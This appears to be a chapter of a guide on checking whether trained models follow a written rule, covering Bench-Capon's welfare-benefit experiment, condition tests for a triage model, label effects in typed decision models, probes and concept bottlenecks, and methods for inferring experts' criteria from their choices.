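A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which met every condition. It divided the other half into six equal groups, made each group fail a different condition, and filled in the remaining facts at random. Every case also included 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between the facts and the answer). On 2,000 new cases of the same kind, they got 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent right.

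He then took claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one or two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have accepted children. The three-layer network's output depended on age, but it accepted people far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary cases. Distance didn't affect the output of any of the networks.

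### Why four conditions were enough

The networks could ignore age and distance because of how the program built the failing cases. A claimant designed to fail on distance had random values for everything else, so she usually failed another condition too, and a network could reject her for that instead.

Bench-Capon calculated how much this helps, assuming that random values fail each condition half the time. Suppose a network has learned four conditions and treats the other two as always met. It correctly rejects the 800 cases designed to fail one of the four it learned. Of the other 400 failing cases, half also fail the first of the four, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, so the network wrongly accepts 25. Its accuracy over all 2,400 cases is about 99 per cent.

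The real figure was probably higher. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) rebuilt the experiment with capital ranging from 0 to £10,000. With those ranges, only about one random claimant in 70 meets the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital. A network that applied those four conditions perfectly and ignored age and distance would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

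The networks' accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent when Bench-Capon tested them on a set in which each ineligible case failed only one condition. If half of the test cases were eligible, as in the reconstruction, a network that had mastered four conditions would have scored 83 per cent. So the networks had probably learned some of those four only roughly.

He then retrained them on cases that each failed only one condition. The networks with one and two hidden layers now scored about 98 per cent on such cases, while the third never scored much above 80. The age thresholds were still 15 years too low, at 45 and 50, but the five-year gap between them was right, and the distance condition was nearly right. The one-layer network scored 99.25 per cent on ordinary cases both before and after retraining, so nobody could tell from that score which version had learned the rule better.

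Whether this happens in practice depends on the cases. Bench-Capon thought that people rarely claim a benefit without some chance of getting it, so real claimants who fail would tend to fail on only one or two conditions. Such cases help a network to learn each condition. He didn't consider this argument conclusive. Medical data could easily show the opposite pattern, because very ill patients tend to have several abnormal findings at once.

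### Repeating the experiment

Steging and colleagues got much the same results with modern software. They also trained networks on 50,000 cases to test whether the problem was just a lack of data. The table shows the approximate percentage of correct decisions.

| Test cases | Trained on ordinary cases | Trained on cases failing one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Failing one condition | 81–83 | 98.5 |
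| Only age and sex vary | 60–65 | 98.5 |
| Only distance and type of patient vary | 64–67 | 97 |

More ordinary training data helped only a little. A network that rejected everybody would get 57.5 per cent of the age cases right, so 60 to 65 per cent is a poor result. With the better training cases, the networks put the thresholds for age and distance in the right places. When the researchers reduced the rule to the age and distance conditions, the networks learned both from either kind of training set, because at most one other failure could then mask the failure of a given condition.

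Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, the part of Dutch law that decides whether somebody must pay for damage they caused. It depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which make 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases got 98 to 99 per cent right on ordinary test cases. One of the rule's requirements is that the act can be attributed to the person, either through their fault or because the law or common opinion makes them answerable. All the other requirements are met in 128 of the possible cases, and this one is not met in 16 of those. They report that the three-layer network wrongly predicted that payment was due in 87.5 per cent of the cases that failed this requirement. That doesn't quite fit the accuracy of 91 to 94 per cent they give for all 128, which implies a lower but still high share, between about half and three quarters.

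Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to pay fail on this requirement alone, so a balanced training set of 500 would contain about four of them. A network could get all such cases wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test.

*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, a later paper by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, uses a more complicated rule. Legal experts had broken down the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights into five issues that depend on 32 facts. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial cases from this structure and measured performance with the Matthews correlation, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The network scored 99.5 on ordinary cases but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. Training on cases that failed only one issue raised the two lower scores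 to 98.3 and 99.1.

The gain was largest with small training sets, which are typical in law. When the researchers changed facts at random without changing the verdicts, the tailored training set still gave better results on the individual issues until they had changed about 40 per cent of the facts. This is encouraging for a clinic with a few hundred imperfectly recorded referrals, although the study's cases were all artificial and the networks received the facts as a table, not as text.

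Experts can also help by explaining individual cases. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe a project in which a rule-learning program misclassified some welfare cases and an expert then explained why those cases failed. Six explanations were enough for the program to find a very accurate set of rules, with only the distance threshold slightly off.

### How to run a condition test

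These experiments suggest a procedure for testing any model, as long as the examiner has the written rule. She could use it, for example, to check whether a triage model uses breathlessness the way the referral guideline says to.

1. She checks that the model does well on ordinary referrals. If it doesn't, the builder has a more basic problem to fix.
2. She writes down what the rule requires of this one condition, including any threshold. Here it is breathlessness at rest.
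3. She builds cases in which nothing else can settle the decision. The rest of the clause has to hold, so every patient has an oxygen saturation of 88. No other clause may make the patient urgent, so nobody has both chest pain and an abnormal ECG. She also leaves out chronic lung disease.
4. She changes only the breathlessness. With four findings, this gives three pairs of patients, who have chest pain, an abnormal ECG or neither. For a number such as age or saturation, she covers the whole range and takes extra values close to the threshold.
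5. She compares every decision with the written rule, and counts errors separately for patients who should be urgent and patients who shouldn't.
6. If the model fails, the builder adds training cases in which only this condition decides, retrains the model and repeats the test with new cases.

A model that had learned only the first half of the doctor's rule would pass this test. It would fail the equivalent test for chest pain, because it would classify all six patients as non-urgent when three are urgent. Each condition therefore needs its own test.

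The separate counts in step 5 matter because a condition test can be lopsided, as the Dutch one was. The same problem comes up in the reasoning puzzles in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025). One witness makes a claim, other witnesses accuse each other of lying, and the model has to say whether to believe the claim. In the puzzles with several lines of accusation, the right answer is "no" 91 per cent of the time, so a model could score 91 per cent by always answering "no". The models tested, from 2024, often failed even short puzzles. Current models would probably do much better, but the design is still useful because a program computes each answer from a formal rule and draws the names and statements at random, so a model can't pass by remembering old test questions.

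A condition test shows how a model's decisions change, but not how the model computes them. Two networks with different internal workings can pass the same test, and so can a model that has memorised the right answer for each test patient. The result also applies only to the cases tested, so a model that handles breathlessness correctly in a form with four findings may still miss it in a rambling letter.

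The test also can't show that the rule is right. If the doctor forgot about heart attacks without chest pain, a model that passes every test will send those patients home. A model may also fail a test because it learned a sound exception that the doctor made in past decisions but never wrote down. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to review the failures before the builder retrains the model to remove them.

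### When a label's name outweighs its definition

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, October 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model uses a written rule just because the rule is part of its input. A typed decision model is a small model that reads a case and a question and returns a probability for each of several options, without writing any text. Each option has a short label, such as "billing", and a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The first such product, Jev, came out in September 2026. The researchers studied two open imitations of it, LAYA, which comes in three versions, and VON.

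For their main test, PolicyBench, the researchers generated customer-support tickets and seven rules for when to pass a ticket on, for example when a customer on the most expensive plan asks for a refund. Each rule appeared only in the definition of an option. The researchers then changed the options' labels but not the definitions. The labels were "escalate" and "hold" with their matching definitions, "A" and "B", or "escalate" and "hold" swapped. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

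| Model | Natural labels | A and B | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA, typed-decisions version | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| LAYA, English version | 79.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model | 78.9% | 90.9% | 83.5% |

If the models had relied only on the definitions, the three columns would be the same. Meaningless labels raised the first LAYA version's score by 15 percentage points. The third version did little better than guessing on PolicyBench, so its results there aren't informative.

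The cause was a small difference in how the programs format the input. LAYA puts the label in front of the definition, as in "escalate: the customer is on the Enterprise plan". VON gives the model only the definition and uses the label afterwards to name the answer. When Azizi and colleagues removed the label from LAYA's input, without retraining, the first version scored 89.1 per cent whatever the labels were. When they added labels to VON's input, its accuracy began to depend on them. An earlier study of Jev had attributed the problem to the component that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, but this experiment didn't change that component. The researchers couldn't test Jev because its code is closed.

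Removing the label lowers accuracy when the label is informative. On three standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the first LAYA version scored 84.9 per cent normally and 80.7 without the labels. With the definitions deleted instead, it scored 85.6, so the definitions added nothing. When the researchers put each definition under another class's name, the unmodified model was right only 13.6 per cent of the time, because it relied on the name.

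The title's claim that labels "override" definitions fits these standard tasks better than PolicyBench, where the models still followed the definitions much of the time and the labels mostly interfered. A request whose label contradicts its definition also confuses people. The comparison between natural labels and the labels A and B is stronger evidence because neither request contains a contradiction. All the affected models are fairly small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the large models that Roberts tested with the clinic's instructions.

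A model applying the referral guideline may rely on associations it already has with the word "urgent" instead of on the clauses. An examiner can check this by asking the same question twice, once with the labels "urgent" and "not urgent" and once with A and B, and comparing the probabilities the model gives. If they differ, the labels are affecting the decision. The examiner doesn't need to know the right answers to run this test.

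She should also look at the guideline's last clause, "otherwise, not urgent". An early version of PolicyBench defined the second option only as "none of the above applies", and swapping A and B changed the first LAYA version's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The effect disappeared once both definitions were equally specific.

The models' confidence can't be relied on to identify their errors. The first LAYA version was normally more confident when it was right, with an AUC of 0.81. With contradictory labels, the AUC fell to 0.24, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would then tend to send the ones the model got right.

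VON also handled negation badly, as did the LAYA models. When the researchers put "Is it false that" in front of a yes-or-no question, the models' probabilities hardly changed, so nearly every answer meant the opposite of what it should. A model can therefore pass the label test and still misread a clause that contains a negation.

### Looking inside the model

Condition tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Explanation tools such as SHAP go a little further by estimating how much each fact contributed to a decision, but they can find the right facts without showing that the model combines them correctly. Steging (2022), in *Responsible AI*, reports a case in which 11 of the 12 relevant facts scored high although the network's decision-making was unsound. Bench-Capon had met a similar problem when he trained a network in reverse, from decisions to facts, to see which facts mattered.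 Two of the irrelevant numbers appeared to matter more than the claimant's sex, and distance appeared to matter very little, which he knew was wrong only because he had written the rule.

If labellers have recorded which conditions each case meets, as well as its final label, the builder can train a model to output the conditions too. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for this purpose in 2020. One part of the model predicts each condition from the case, and another part makes the decision using only those predictions. In a triage model, the first part would estimate from the letter whether the patient has low oxygen, breathlessness, chest pain and an abnormal ECG. A doctor who sees that the model has missed the breathlessness can correct that value and see how the decision changes. Koh and colleagues tested such models on knee X-rays and pictures of birds, and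 found them about as accurate as ordinary models.

Such labels would also have helped with the welfare benefit. A claimant who failed on distance usually failed on something else too, so the network could learn very little about distance from the final decision. A separate label for distance would have been informative in all 2,400 cases.

However, a bottleneck can leak information beyond the listed conditions, because the first part usually passes on a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the first part gives breathless patients 0.9 for breathlessness if they are old and 0.8 if they are young. The second part can then use age, although nobody listed it as a condition. Mahinpei and colleagues described this kind of leakage in 2021. Rounding every prediction to yes or no removes most of it, but can lower accuracy if the list of conditions is incomplete.

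A model can also predict a condition from something that only tends to accompany it. For example, it might predict breathlessness because the letter mentions an inhaler. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) checked which parts of a picture a bottleneck model used to predict each concept, and found that these parts often had no meaningful connection with the concept. So an examiner should run condition tests on the predicted conditions as well as on the decision.

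A probe interferes less with the model. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a condition from the finished model's internal activations. Xie and colleagues' classifier for grading answers was a probe, and its success shows that a small model can contain a better judgement than the one it outputs.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. A language model that reads "she is breathless in bed" will probably represent the breathlessness somewhere, even if its decision depends only on the ECG. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this by removing information about a grammatical property from a language model's activations and measuring how much worse its predictions became. How well a probe could read the property was a poor guide to how much the model needed it. A powerful enough probe can also learn the condition from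 the training labels, so careful researchers compare it with one trained on random labels.

An examiner can combine probing with an intervention by removing the information the probe uses to detect breathlessness. If the decision for a patient with low oxygen stays the same, the model probably isn't using that information. A changed decision is weaker evidence that the model does use it, because the removal may have damaged something else.

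### When only choices exist

A builder who collected only pairwise choices has no written rule to test and no labels for conditions. But several methods try to work out the experts' criteria from the choices, and most of them use language models.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2024, turns a set of choices into a short list of principles. A language model generates possible reasons why people preferred one answer in a pair to the other. The method groups similar reasons, then tests each remaining principle by having a language model apply it to many pairs and counting how often the result matches people's choices. The best principles form a "constitution". Finally, the method checks whether a model guided only by this constitution can reproduce the original choices.

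"What's In My Human Feedback?" (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) converts each pair of answers into numbers and uses a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to describe their difference with a few features from a larger set. A language model gives the features names such as "uses more jokes", and a regression estimates how strongly each one predicts the choice. In seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an opaque model could predict. The features also revealed disagreements between groups. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, for instance, while the labellers behind two other datasets marked them down. The method can also identify preferences that can't be measured with a dataset because the answers in each pair hardly differ on the relevant feature.

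In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have the language model propose criteria before anyone makes a choice. It processes pairs of options, such as two ways of handling a moral dilemma, and lists reasons for choosing each. The method condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, and finds the direction for each one in an embedding (a numerical representation of the text). It then fits a person's choices along these directions. Because every direction has a name, the program can display its conclusions in words. For example, after someone picks a film, it can display that they seem to love highly emotional films, and they can keep, remove or change that conclusion.

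In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, fitting people's choices along the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further. People also preferred the resulting profiles. The dimensions account for only about 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options in the embedding for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6 per cent for answers from language models. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since much of that variation may not matter to anybody. But the profile can't include a criterion that the language model didn't generate.

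Another approach is to approximate the model with a logic program. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) start with a network trained to predict which recipes people prefer. They use the network to compare many recipes, then use a program called ILASP to search for a short set of rules that gives the same answers. The rules are weak constraints, which add penalties for particular features of a recipe, and the recipe with the lower total is preferred. ILASP can approximate the whole network or only its behaviour around one recipe. It slows down sharply as the number of features grows, so they first compress the features statistically.

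They judge the rules mainly by fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network on the recipes tested. High fidelity isn't evidence about the people whose choices the network learned from. It can also hide a missing rule, just as accuracy did for the welfare benefit. If the full referral rule and its first half give different answers for one patient in 50, the first half alone has 98 per cent fidelity to a model that follows the full rule.

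Every criterion these methods produce is a hypothesis about the data, and a good fit isn't enough to confirm it. For example, "choose the patient with more findings" correctly predicts most of the choices that the referral doctor's rule settles. In the rest, both patients have the same number of findings, so none of these choices contradicts the criterion. An automatic method could reasonably report it as her main criterion, although she doesn't count findings at all.

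The language model that proposes the criteria adds another risk, because it tends to suggest reasons that sound sensible in general. If longer answers also give more safety advice, both "is longer" and "gives safety advice" will fit the judgments, and the second is more flattering. It is worth asking people whether they agree with the explanation, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, but people can endorse a wrong description of themselves.

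A better check is to make new pairs that isolate the proposed criterion. To test whether the doctor counts findings, the examiner could show her two patients with two findings each. Both have low oxygen, but the first also has breathlessness and the second has chest pain. If she keeps choosing the first, something other than the number of findings matters to her. The examiner can give the same pairs to the model. Once the doctor has confirmed a criterion and its limits in writing, it can go into a guideline and the examiner can use it for ordinary condition tests.

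### Comparing stated and fitted weights

If the experts gave direct weights, the examiner can compare them with the weights that best describe the model's behaviour. In a simple additive model, these are the coefficients. For a neural network, she has the network score many invented cases and fits a regression to the scores, as psychologists do with expert judges. She can use thousands of cases in which the criteria vary independently, which would tire a human judge. But if two criteria always went together in the training data, training may have divided the weight between them arbitrarily.

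She should compare trade-offs rather than raw weights, because weights depend on the range of each criterion. The hospital committee's weights implied that an extra month of life was worth $10,000. Suppose an extra month raises a drug's score in the trained model by 0.30, and a saving of $10,000 raises it by 0.15. A month is then worth $20,000 in the model, twice the committee's figure.

The difference doesn't show whether the committee or the model is wrong. The committee may have set its weights without thinking about the ranges, or the model may have learned from past decisions in which members were more generous than they claimed. The regression may also describe the model badly, which the examiner can check by testing how well it predicts the model's scores on further cases.

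Matching weights don't show that a model learned the expert's rule. A model that follows the doctor's referral rule exactly has equal fitted weights for the four findings, but so does a model that calls every patient with two or more findings urgent. The two models disagree about four of the 16 possible patients, including the one with only low oxygen and chest pain. To tell them apart, the examiner has to compare their decisions on patients they disagree about.
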